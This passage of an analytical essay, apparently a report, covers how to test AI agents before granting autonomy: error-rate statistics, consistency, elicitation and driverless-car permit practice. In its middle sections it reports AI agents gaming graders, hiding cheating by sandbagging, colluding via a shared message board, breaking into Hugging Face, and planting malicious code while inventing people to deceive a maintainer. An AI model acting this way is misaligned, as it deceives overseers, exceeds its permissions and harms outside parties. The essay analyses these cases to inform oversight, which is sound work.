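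If the company in the same example suspended accounts for 30 days before deleting anything, the acceptable error rate would rise to 2%. About 150 cases without an error would then be enough, compared with about 30,000 for irreversible closures. For a small company, making the action reversible may be the only way to get enough evidence.

### Pooling and splitting the evidence

Companies can get a large sample quickly by counting several kinds of decision together, but the total may hide a serious weakness. Suppose an agent makes ten kinds of decision equally often, with an error rate of 0.5% on each of the first nine and 10% on the tenth. Its average error rate is (9 × 0.5% + 10%) / 10, or 1.45%, so it would meet a 2% limit on overall errors despite its 10% error rate on the tenth kind.

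A careful reader of the results might notice that most of the errors came from one kind of case, but this is harder when that kind is rare. If it made up 2% of the cases, a sample of 250 would contain about five, and an agent with 90% accuracy on that kind would have a 59% chance of getting all five right.

Separate tests avoid this problem but need far more cases. At 250 reviews for each of 20 kinds of decision, the company needs 5,000. If it could review only 250 decisions in total, each kind would get about 12, and 12 cases without an error leave an upper limit of 22% on the error rate. Utah accepted a similar need for more reviews when it began counting Doctronic's renewals separately for each medication group.

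Separate tests also give an agent more chances to pass by luck. If its error rate were exactly at the limit on all 20 kinds, it would have a 5% chance of passing each test, so on average it would pass one. Repeated attempts have the same effect. A developer who submitted ten slightly different versions of an unfit agent, each with a 5% chance of passing, would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one through.

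The company doesn't need the same number of reviews for every kind of decision. A couple of hundred is plenty for routine refunds, and it should use the rest for decisions where errors do more harm. It can also group decisions that it has good reason to believe are similar, such as refunds for late parcels and refunds for lost ones. But if it groups them only because each kind has too few cases, it is pooling again.

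### A general score as a starting estimate

The company usually knows something about the agent before the test, but the calculations so far have ignored this. The underlying model may have a high general capability score, or the agent may have done well on other kinds of decision. The company can use Bayesian statistics to count that evidence without letting it replace the test.

The company first expresses what it expects as a prior, a distribution over possible error rates. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a / (a + b). Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, explain that a Beta(a, b) prior carries as much information as having already seen a errors in a + b cases. After r errors in n new cases, the distribution becomes

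Beta(a + r, b + n − r).

If the agent's general results suggest an error rate of about 1%, and the company gives them the weight of 100 cases, the company's prior for the error rate is Beta(1, 99). After 250 cases without an error, this becomes Beta(1, 349), with a mean of about 0.3%. After 250 cases with 10 errors, it becomes Beta(11, 339), with a mean of about 3.1%. Either way, the new evidence counts for more than the general results because it has two and a half times the weight.

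The right weight depends on how much ability varies between kinds of decision. If agents that average 1% errors are close to 1% on everything, results on other work are nearly as good as results on refunds. If they are superb at some things and terrible at others, the average reveals little about refunds. For a Beta prior, the weight follows from the mean m and the standard deviation s of the error rates across kinds:

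a + b = m(1 − m) / s² − 1.

| Spread of error rates between kinds (s) | Weight of the prior | Estimate after 250 clean cases | Estimate after 10 errors in 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percentage points | about 2,500 cases | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 1 percentage point | about 100 cases | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| 3 percentage points | about 10 cases | 0.04% | 3.9% |

In the top row, ten errors in 250 cases (4%) hardly change the company's estimate. This is the statistical version of Epoch AI's "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on everything. The bottom row is closer to the "contingent" world. The estimate there is very low after a clean record because an agent whose error rate averages 1% but varies widely between kinds of task must be almost perfect at most kinds and very bad at a few. After 250 cases without an error, refunds are very unlikely to be one of those few.

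The uneven results on SemiAnalysis's benchmark are a reason to use a weak prior for unfamiliar work. The benchmark's tasks are much harder than refund decisions, so results may vary less across office work. The company could estimate this variation from its own results once it had tested several kinds of decision.

When the acceptable error rate is very low, the prior can matter more than the test, and two companies with the same test results but different priors could reach opposite decisions. The cost rule compares expected costs, which depend on the mean of the distribution, not its upper limit. With the Beta(1, 99) prior, the mean falls to 0.01% after 9,900 clean closures, a third of the number that the 95% limit requires. The weakest prior in the table requires about 1,000 clean closures, and the strongest about 245,000.

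Winkler and colleagues warn about this sensitivity, but they don't think analysts should ignore what they already know. In one example, an older X-ray dye causes serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new dye, twelve times the known risk of the old one. A prior based on the old dye's record gives a limit of 0.11%. This lower limit is more sensible if the dyes are similar, but it could dangerously understate the new dye's risk if they aren't.

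Winkler and colleagues also show that a pessimistic estimate of a test's error rate can be the less cautious choice. A screening test for rare metabolic disorders had produced about 13,000 correct negatives when a co-author's newborn daughter became the first baby to test positive. They calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder using the upper limit for the rate of false alarms, and a 5.3% chance using the mean of a distribution that included expert knowledge. The supposedly conservative estimate made a real illness look less likely. A company that overstated how often its fraud checker raised false alarms could make the same mistake and ignore a real fraud.

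The upper limit is still useful. A company that can't survive a run of wrong closures should consider how high the error rate might be as well as its expected value. It could use the mean to compare costs and the upper limit to decide whether it could bear the worst plausible result.

### Succeeding every time

An average success rate does not show how often an agent will succeed several times in a row. If a task has ten steps and the agent has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it completes the task 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. To complete it 90% of the time, it must get each step right about 99% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, since something like a confusing account history can cause errors at several steps of the same task. The agent then completes more tasks than the formula predicts, because its errors are concentrated in fewer tasks.

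Researchers measure consistency by giving an agent the same task repeatedly. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. Researchers estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded. For example, if an agent succeeds in four trials out of five, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain only successes, so its estimated pass^2 is 60%. They then average the estimates over all the tasks.

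τ-bench introduced pass^k in 2024, and its tasks resemble the subscription company's work. *CAST* (2026) describes 115 retail tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a policy and uses tools to handle cancellations, returns and exchanges. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, succeeded in 61% of attempts on average, but it succeeded in all eight attempts on only 25% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, the 25% would have been 0.61⁸, or 2%. So GPT-4o must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks, and inconsistently or almost never on others.

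Consistent failures are easier to manage than erratic ones. Suppose one agent always fails on the same 10% of refund claims and another fails on a random 10%. A good task-specific test could identify the kinds of claim the first agent gets wrong, and the company could send those to a clerk. Sorting claims by kind wouldn't help with the second agent, but the company could run it several times on each claim and escalate whenever the answers differed.

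The broadest study of how consistently agents perform on repeated tasks is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026). They tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, running each task five times. The tasks came from τ-bench's airline section and from GAIA, a benchmark of 165 research and file-handling tasks. For each task they computed (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and then averaged the results. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, but only 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five.

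This consistency score was low for all the models, and even the newest did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models find more ways to attempt a task. An overall reliability score, which also covered robustness and how well agents predicted their own success, rose moderately on τ-bench over the two years but barely rose on GAIA.

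The researchers also found that most models coped well with technical faults, such as a tool timing out, but many did worse when only the wording of the instructions changed. The paper gives "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as an example of two requests that an agent should treat the same way. On the airline tasks, the most common rule violations were wrong charges and refunds. A company that relies on escalation needs an agent whose confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Recent models had generally got better at this on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

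The study by Rabanser and colleagues is clearly limited, since they used only 26 airline tasks and one agent setup per benchmark, and the newest OpenAI model they tested was GPT-5.5. Consistency also matters less as a separate measure when average success is very high. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time must have a pass^8 of at least 92%, however its failures are spread. The gap between average and repeated success is widest for agents of moderate ability.

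They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. This is plainly right for account closures but seems too strict as a general rule. By the cost rule, a 10% error rate was just tolerable for $40 refunds, whether or not the errors were predictable.

Newer results suggest that consistency depends on the kind of decision as well as the model. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), published in October, tests agents on multi-stage analytical work and groups the tasks by whether the agent should go ahead, divert or stop. Each agent attempted each task three times. On tasks where it should go ahead, GLM-5.3-Flash got every decision right in at least one attempt on 54% of tasks, and in all three attempts on 31%. It was less consistent on tasks where it should stop, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on those. GPT-6 Astra never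 got a stopping task right on one attempt and wrong on another.

Of the 13 agents, 11 did not get any of the 18 tasks that called for a diversion right three times in a row, and the best agent did so on only two (11%). This is a small sample, but recognising that the planned route is wrong is close to what an office agent must do when it escalates, and a company could easily miss this weakness if it tested only straightforward claims.

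Even a stable pass^k can hide changes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that pass^k is an average over tasks, so an agent could become more consistent on some tasks and less consistent on others while the average stays the same. The paper compares repeated runs task by task instead. The subscription company could do the same with its old claims whenever it changed the agent's instructions.

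### Where the formulas mislead

All the limits above assume independent cases, but real cases are often related. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost at once to renew a second or third prescription. If the agent has misunderstood a patient's history, it may get all three renewals wrong for the same reason. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per patient and ρ is the correlation between their results. With three renewals per patient and a correlation of 0.5, 250 renewals count as only 125 independent cases, and the limit for a record with no errors doubles to 2.4%.

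Clumping can be worse in an office. If one storm delayed 250 parcels, the refund claims would test little more than whether the agent understands the rule about storms. The company would learn more from 250 claims spread over a year.

The formulas also include only the errors that somebody noticed. If reviewers catch only half of an agent's errors, 250 renewals with no flagged errors put the upper limit on its error rate at 2.4% instead of 1.2%. If they catch 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, the limit would be nearly 9%.

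A disagreement isn't always an error, either. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that when physicians disagreed with the AI's recommendation to renew a prescription, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Some of those renewals may have been safe, and some that the physicians and the AI both approved may have been wrong.

A test can't reliably measure an error rate lower than that of its own answer key. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys. If the subscription company's staff decided 2% of its old refund claims wrongly, a perfect agent tested against those decisions would appear to have a 2% error rate. The company would have to recheck every disagreement to find out who was right, and it would still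 miss the claims on which the agent repeated a clerk's mistake.

Most companies could not afford a test sample large enough to detect rare disasters. An agent that makes one catastrophic error per 10,000 decisions has a 97.5% chance of making none in 250. Rabanser and colleagues note that the strictest international standard for industrial safety systems requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, and showing this would take about 300,000 cases without such a failure. The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without such an error to demonstrate that. Engineers in these fields also work out in advance how a system could fail, and nuclear regulators model thousands of possible failures for a reactor.

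A company can do something similar by building its test around the dangerous cases. Suppose the drug has become dangerous for the patient in one renewal in 1,000. A sample of 250 ordinary renewals has only a 22% chance of containing even one such case. If clinicians instead wrote 250 realistic dangerous cases and the agent refused or escalated them all, its error rate on such cases would probably be below 1.2%. The agent would then wrongly approve no more than about 12 dangerous renewals per million, a far lower limit than 250 ordinary cases could establish. But clinicians can write cases only for dangers they have thought of, and the result holds only if the danger is as hard to recognise in their invented patients as in real ones.

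## Whether test results carry over to unsupervised use

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network in all 12 of its attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). With a five-hour limit, AISI would have recorded 12 failures. Running more trials makes a company less likely to be misled by a lucky result, but it doesn't help if the testers gave the agent more time, better tools or closer supervision than it will have at work.

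### What elicitation changes

To get the best performance from a model, evaluators can improve its instructions, add tools, allow more computing or train it further. The subscription company could do all four with its refund agent.

The company might start with a one-line prompt asking the agent to decide each claim. Adding the full refund policy and some worked examples would probably raise the score, because the agent would no longer have to guess the rules. A parcel-tracking tool would let it check whether a delivery was late. The company could then pay for more computing, so that the agent could reason for longer or decide each claim several times. Finally, the company could train the model on thousands of its clerks' past decisions.

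Suppose the agent has the policy and the tracking tool, and gets 88% of claims right. If the company runs it three times on each claim and takes the majority answer, and the errors are independent, the chance of a correct decision is

0.88³ + 3 × 0.88² × 0.12 ≈ 0.96.

With three runs per claim instead of one, the error rate falls from 12% to 4% without any change to the model. In the earlier example the company could tolerate errors in 10% of refunds, so this agent would qualify with three runs but not with one. If the company tested it with three runs and then switched to one to save money, it would be relying on an agent that should have failed the test. The gain from extra runs would be smaller if the agent tended to repeat the same mistake.

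AISI's results on an earlier 32-step simulated attack may show the effect of further training. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10. The newer version was probably better, because it also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had managed before. Without that second result, luck could easily explain the gap between 3 and 6.

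The choice of test material can matter even more than the set-up. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. The subscription company's claims are private, so the model is unlikely to have seen them. But testing on claims from before a change in the refund policy could similarly mislead the company.

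Difficulty ratings don't help much in predicting where an agent will fail. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges in the firm's tests, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none in the top category.

### The most a model can do and what it usually does

A competence test should measure what the agent will ordinarily do in the set-up the company deploys. When testing for danger, evaluators should elicit as much capability as they can, but a heavily elicited competence score overstates how well the agent will work in deployment.

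AISI designed its December test to find the most the models could do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security than the one in the 32-step attack and no planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

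Switching off the safeguards makes sense in a danger test, because a determined attacker might get round them or steal the model, but the result then doesn't describe the public version. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help in its tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lack of defenders and the setup error both made the attack easier than a real one. Twelve successes in 12 attempts would put the success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence, but only under these test conditions.

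*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless said organisations must reassess their resilience now. That is a sensible response to a test of dangerous capabilities, because defenders need time to prepare and it would be reckless to wait until someone had repeated the result against a defended network.

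The same result would be poor evidence for letting the model repair a hospital's network unsupervised. It shows that the model is very good at finding weaknesses, but not how often it would fix one without disconnecting a ward, since an attacker can crash several machines on the way in and still succeed. The result also counts only completed runs. Evaluators looking for a model's best performance can reasonably leave out runs that broke down for technical reasons, but a hospital should count them if the same breakdown could happen during a repair.

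To avoid this problem, a company can fix the agent's instructions, tools, computing budget and number of runs before the test, then deploy exactly that set-up. It can still use elicitation to improve the agent, as long as the deployed version keeps the improvements. The same caution applies to claims that users give agents less autonomy than the agents can handle, because a model's best test results may come from a set-up that those users don't have.

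### Models that recognise a test

A model may also deliberately do worse on a test than it could, or detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, a document describing the model's tests and risks. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Evaluators worry most about models hiding their ability, whereas this model was hiding its cheating. The case still shows that a model can choose a lower score because of what an observer might think.

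Models don't always mention in their written reasoning that they are thinking about a grader, so someone who reads only the reasoning can miss it. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

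Deliberate underperformance is a greater threat to tests for dangerous abilities than to tests of competence. A model that hides its hacking ability may escape restrictions it needs. If an agent hides its skill at processing refunds, the company just keeps paying clerks to review its work.

Test awareness can make competence tests misleading, because an agent that takes extra care when it suspects a test will look more competent than it is. It also threatens any test of whether a model behaves well. A task-specific test using real refund claims is harder to recognise than a benchmark, because the claims look like ordinary work, while benchmark questions are often recognisable as test questions. The company could make its test even harder to recognise by having the agent decide new claims as they arrive, without acting on them, while clerks decide the same claims separately.

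An agent can also pass a test by cheating. Højmark and colleagues report that METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with one of its standard set-ups. The subscription company could accidentally make cheating easy. If an old customer record used in the test shows that a clerk paid a $40 refund, the agent can copy that decision without understanding the claim.

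### Learning to side with the grader

Underperformance, test awareness and cheating can all come from a model's attention to how it is being judged. Reinforcement learning may encourage this attention. In this kind of training, an automated grader scores the model's attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers want the model to learn to do the task well, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

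Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated what the grader rewards from what OpenAI's leadership prefers. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task while the leadership preferred honesty, and in the other's it was the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

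The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preference and someone else's. If they had described only the grader's preference, the model might have assumed that the developer wanted the same thing, and following the grader would not have shown disloyalty. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a model might recognise them as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and submitted the code that the user would prefer.

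| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's 9% would look good in an honesty test, but its honesty depended on what it thought would earn a high score. The early version's odds of breaking the promise (the rate of breaking it divided by the rate of keeping it) were about twice as high under the first belief, while the late version's were nearly 70 times as high.

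The effect extended beyond promises to coding style. The researchers taught the models about conflicting preferences on harmless style choices, then tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions favoured the grader's preferences more, though the strength of the trend varied. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points. This suggests that learning to cheat on some tasks can change a model's behaviour on others.

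These were unreleased versions of an old model without safety training, so the percentages don't describe any product. All the tests involved coding, where Højmark and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest. They also argue that such a model may behave unpredictably without a grader, but the experiment changed only what the models believed about the grader and did not remove it.

Even so, the findings are a problem for any scheme that lets an agent act alone after a period of supervised use. The agent may learn what its reviewers approve rather than what the company's policy requires. Its agreement rate with reviewers would be high either way, and the difference might appear only after they had stopped checking.

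### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

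The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to retrieve a piece of data by exploiting one specified flaw in a program. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited that way, so some agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

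Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without exploiting the flaws. They didn't simply submit these answers, because they believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them. OpenAI had set up no such check, and the answers would have earned full marks. Much of what the agents did next, including the attack, was an attempt to understand or deceive the check they imagined. Like the late version of o3, they acted on what they believed about the grader.

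The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' work, and 21 as aiming to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The rest were mostly or entirely an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

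These agents' attack was a failure of conduct, meaning what an agent chooses to do with its abilities, rather than a lack of skill. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 records, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

At the subscription company, an agent with the same fault might alter a customer's record when it failed to find an order, so that its decision looked correct. It might still get full marks on a test that compared only its refund decisions with the clerks' decisions.

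### Passing separately and failing together

If conduct depends mainly on the model, testing each kind of decision separately gives less protection than it seems to. The company might test its agent on queries, refunds and closures and get good results on all three. But the same model makes all three kinds of decision, so if it behaves well only when it expects to be checked, it could pass every test and then misbehave in all three jobs once the checks stop.

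A larger company's agent might make 20 kinds of decision, each with a 1% chance of going badly wrong in any month. If the causes are unrelated, two or more kinds will fail in the same month only about 1.7% of the time, and all 20 will practically never fail together. If one shared disposition causes all the failures, the chance for each kind is still 1%, but all 20 will fail at once about every eight years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, and testing each kind separately would not reveal the difference.

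Something similar happened at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that were already using the message board before the attack. More than 90% of them quickly joined in, although they had many different tasks, but they were also influencing one another. Agents that never communicate might fail together less often, which is a reason to limit what they can pass to one another. At the subscription company, agents could use even the notes field in a customer's record as a message board.

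One reply is that conduct also depends on the task, so a company should test conduct in the job the agent will do. The same incident provides good evidence that the task matters. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes OpenAI's own finding that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the hardest 22%, so a hard task was about 47 times as likely to come up as an easier one. An agent handling routine refunds may be under much less pressure to cheat.

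The agents also objected to some questionable actions but not others. When one asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access, another vetoed the idea because it would be manipulating a real person. Yet these agents were already using a system they had broken into. A single score for "good conduct" would have poorly predicted what they would refuse to do. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat siding with the grader as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks, since a model might do it in coding but not in conversation.

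There is also evidence that the choice of model matters whatever the task. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July, in which seven models had open internet access and their cyber safeguards were switched off. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, one of the 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 by the other five models. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

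This comparison is weaker than it looks. The nine runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The exercise also supports both sides of the argument. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, and AISI thinks such tasks encourage misconduct. But in others, the agent broke the rules even though it had the instructions it needed to succeed without doing so. AISI can't tell how strongly the agent believed it was in a fictional test. If it believed this, it may have behaved worse than it would in real work, so test awareness doesn't necessarily make a model look better.

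The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, which makes it hard to blame a single faulty test or developer. However, we can't tell how common misconduct is from the number of incidents without knowing the number of runs, and the worst cases tend to come from tests of hacking ability with safeguards switched off.

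An agent's conduct therefore seems to depend on both the model and the situation. A general test of a model's dispositions can show a company that the model cheats in many settings, but it can't show what would lead the agent to cheat in the company's own work.

### Testing conduct in place

OpenAI tests conduct partly with a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, described in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. If a kind of misconduct never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks, its true rate would probably be below 1 in 18,000. That would be strong evidence about conduct in coding work at OpenAI, but the subscription company's agent would have different incentives to misbehave.

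The company can run a smaller version while the agent is still handling only small refunds. Clerks can review a random sample after the money has gone out, without signalling to the agent which claims they will check. They should look at how it reached each decision, including any records it changed and whether it admitted what it could not find out. Reviewing refunds afterwards risks $40 at a time, so the company can afford this. For account closures, it would need the 30-day suspension first, so that clerks could still reverse a bad decision.

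The test should also include claims that nobody could decide properly, because impossible tasks played a part in both the OpenAI and AISI incidents. Old refund claims are unlikely to include any, since a clerk decided every one of them. The company would have to write some itself, with contradictory records or a missing order, and see whether the agent escalates them or makes something up.

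## Where one kind of decision ends and when permission lapses

A task-specific test covers one kind of decision, but somebody has to decide which cases belong to that kind. Two sensible managers can sort the same cases differently and so disagree about what the agent may do alone. This is probably the hardest objection to task-specific tests, because collecting more cases doesn't settle the disagreement.

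### One set of refunds, sorted two ways

Suppose the subscription company tests its agent on 1,000 old refund claims. Some are for late parcels, and others are from customers who said the company charged them after they cancelled, which is harder to check. A wrong small refund costs $40, as in the earlier example, and a wrong large one costs $200. The cost rule therefore lets the agent get up to 10% of small refunds wrong, but only 2% of large ones.

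| | Small refunds | Large refunds | All amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcel | 6 errors in 600 (1%) | 1 in 100 (1%) | 7 in 700 (1%) |
| Charged after cancelling | 30 in 200 (15%) | 15 in 100 (15%) | 45 in 300 (15%) |
| All reasons | 36 in 800 (4.5%) | 16 in 200 (8%) | 52 in 1,000 (5.2%) |

If a manager sorts the claims by amount, the agent's error rate is 4.5% on small refunds, which is within the limit, and 8% on large ones, which isn't. The agent may then pay every small refund without supervision. Sorting them by reason instead gives an error rate of 1% on claims for late parcels, which is within both limits, and 15% on cancellations, which exceeds both. The agent may then pay late-parcel claims of any amount, and a clerk checks every cancellation claim.

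Sorting by reason works better here because the agent's accuracy depends on the reason and not on the amount. But the amount still matters because it determines what an error costs. If the company sorts by both, it has only 100 large late-parcel claims to judge by. One error in 100 gives a 95% upper limit of 4.7% on the error rate, so the agent fails the 2% standard. If the company treats all late-parcel claims as one kind, seven errors in 700 give an upper limit of 1.9%, and the agent passes. The test results are the same in both cases, so permission depends on whether the company believes that large claims are no harder than small ones. That is plausible if the agent only has to check a delivery date, but not if fraudsters prefer large claims.

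Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes with different error rates, and the mathematics doesn't determine which class to use. Using one general score doesn't avoid the choice, even if task boundaries seem arbitrary, because it puts every case in a single class. In this example, that class has an error rate of 5.2%, which is wrong for both kinds of claim.

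The company can at least choose its groups before seeing the results, so that it can't search for a grouping that lets the agent pass. Afterwards it can look for differences within each group. Among small refunds, error rates of 6 in 600 and 30 in 200 are too far apart to be luck, so the company should split that group. On clinicians' advice, Utah similarly proposed separate conditions for particular drugs.

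### The operating domain of a driverless car

Makers of driverless cars have the most developed practice for stating where a permission ends. California requires each company to define an operational design domain, the conditions in which its system can drive properly, such as areas, road types, speeds, weather and times of day. *Levels of Autonomy*, by Smakman, Soder and colleagues, draws on the rules for driverless vehicles to classify AI agents, in order to work out who is liable for harm.

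Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a very wide operating domain. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers all road types including freeways, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog, within a mapped area. It excludes driverless operation only when snow or ice is widespread on the road, though Waymo may set narrower limits at any time. The company reports that its technology transfers very well to new places, but it still validates the system in each new area before removing the driver. A company deploying AI agents might combine the two grounds for permission in a similar way, treating general ability as a reason to expect success and using a local test to confirm it.

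Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* describes three stages in the state's permits. A company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to deploy its vehicles commercially. For ordinary cars, it must complete at least 50,000 test miles at each phase.

*Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the 2026 rules of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), sets out the evidence a company needs to deploy its vehicles. The company must drive its test miles throughout the intended domain and report a year of collisions, braking events and immobilised vehicles. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence on topics including the AI, cybersecurity and daily operations. To add an area or road type, it must drive another 25,000 test miles throughout the new domain and update its safety case. The company must also certify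 that its vehicles are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside the domain. The DMV approves the application if it is satisfied that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

Waymo widened its operating area in steps under earlier versions of these rules, and *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) gives the dates. The DMV decides whether the cars can drive safely, and the California Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may sell driverless rides.

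| DMV approval | Area | Commission's approval |
|---|---|---|
| By December 2022 | San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | August 2023 |
| January 2024 | Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | March 2024 |
| March 2025 | More of the Peninsula, including San José | May 2025 |
| November 2025 | More of Northern and Southern California | August 2026 |

The required mileage is too small to show that a system crashes less than people do. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average human driver would have an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a 91% chance of covering 25,000. Crashes that cause serious injury are rarer, at about 0.21 per million miles, so a company would have to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that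 its system was no worse than people. The test miles can reveal common problems in a new area, but the DMV has to rely on the safety case for rare ones.

### What Waymo's crash record covers

Waymo now has far more evidence than the rules require. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's safety data. They had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. They also had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

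The comparison counts Waymo's crashes, whoever was at fault, from reports it must file with the federal government. The human rates come from police records in the same cities. Waymo adjusts them to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because some streets are more dangerous than others. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it publishes the list of crashes so that other researchers can repeat the analysis.

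Human drivers would have had 58 serious crashes over the miles Waymo drove, and Waymo had three. Even if Waymo was lucky, an expected number much above nine would be hard to reconcile with three crashes, and nine is still about 85% below the human figure. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* reports an objection from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety that Waymo's miles are a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion Americans drove in 2023. This objection is weak because the clarity of the result depends on how many crashes human drivers would have had over Waymo's miles, and 58 is enough.

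However, the reduction varies by type of crash and by city. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Across cities, the reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. The human benchmarks exclude freeways, so we can't tell from this record whether Waymo is safer than people there.

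### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Its approved domain included freeways but didn't mention construction zones, and in spring 2026 its cars began driving into those zones.

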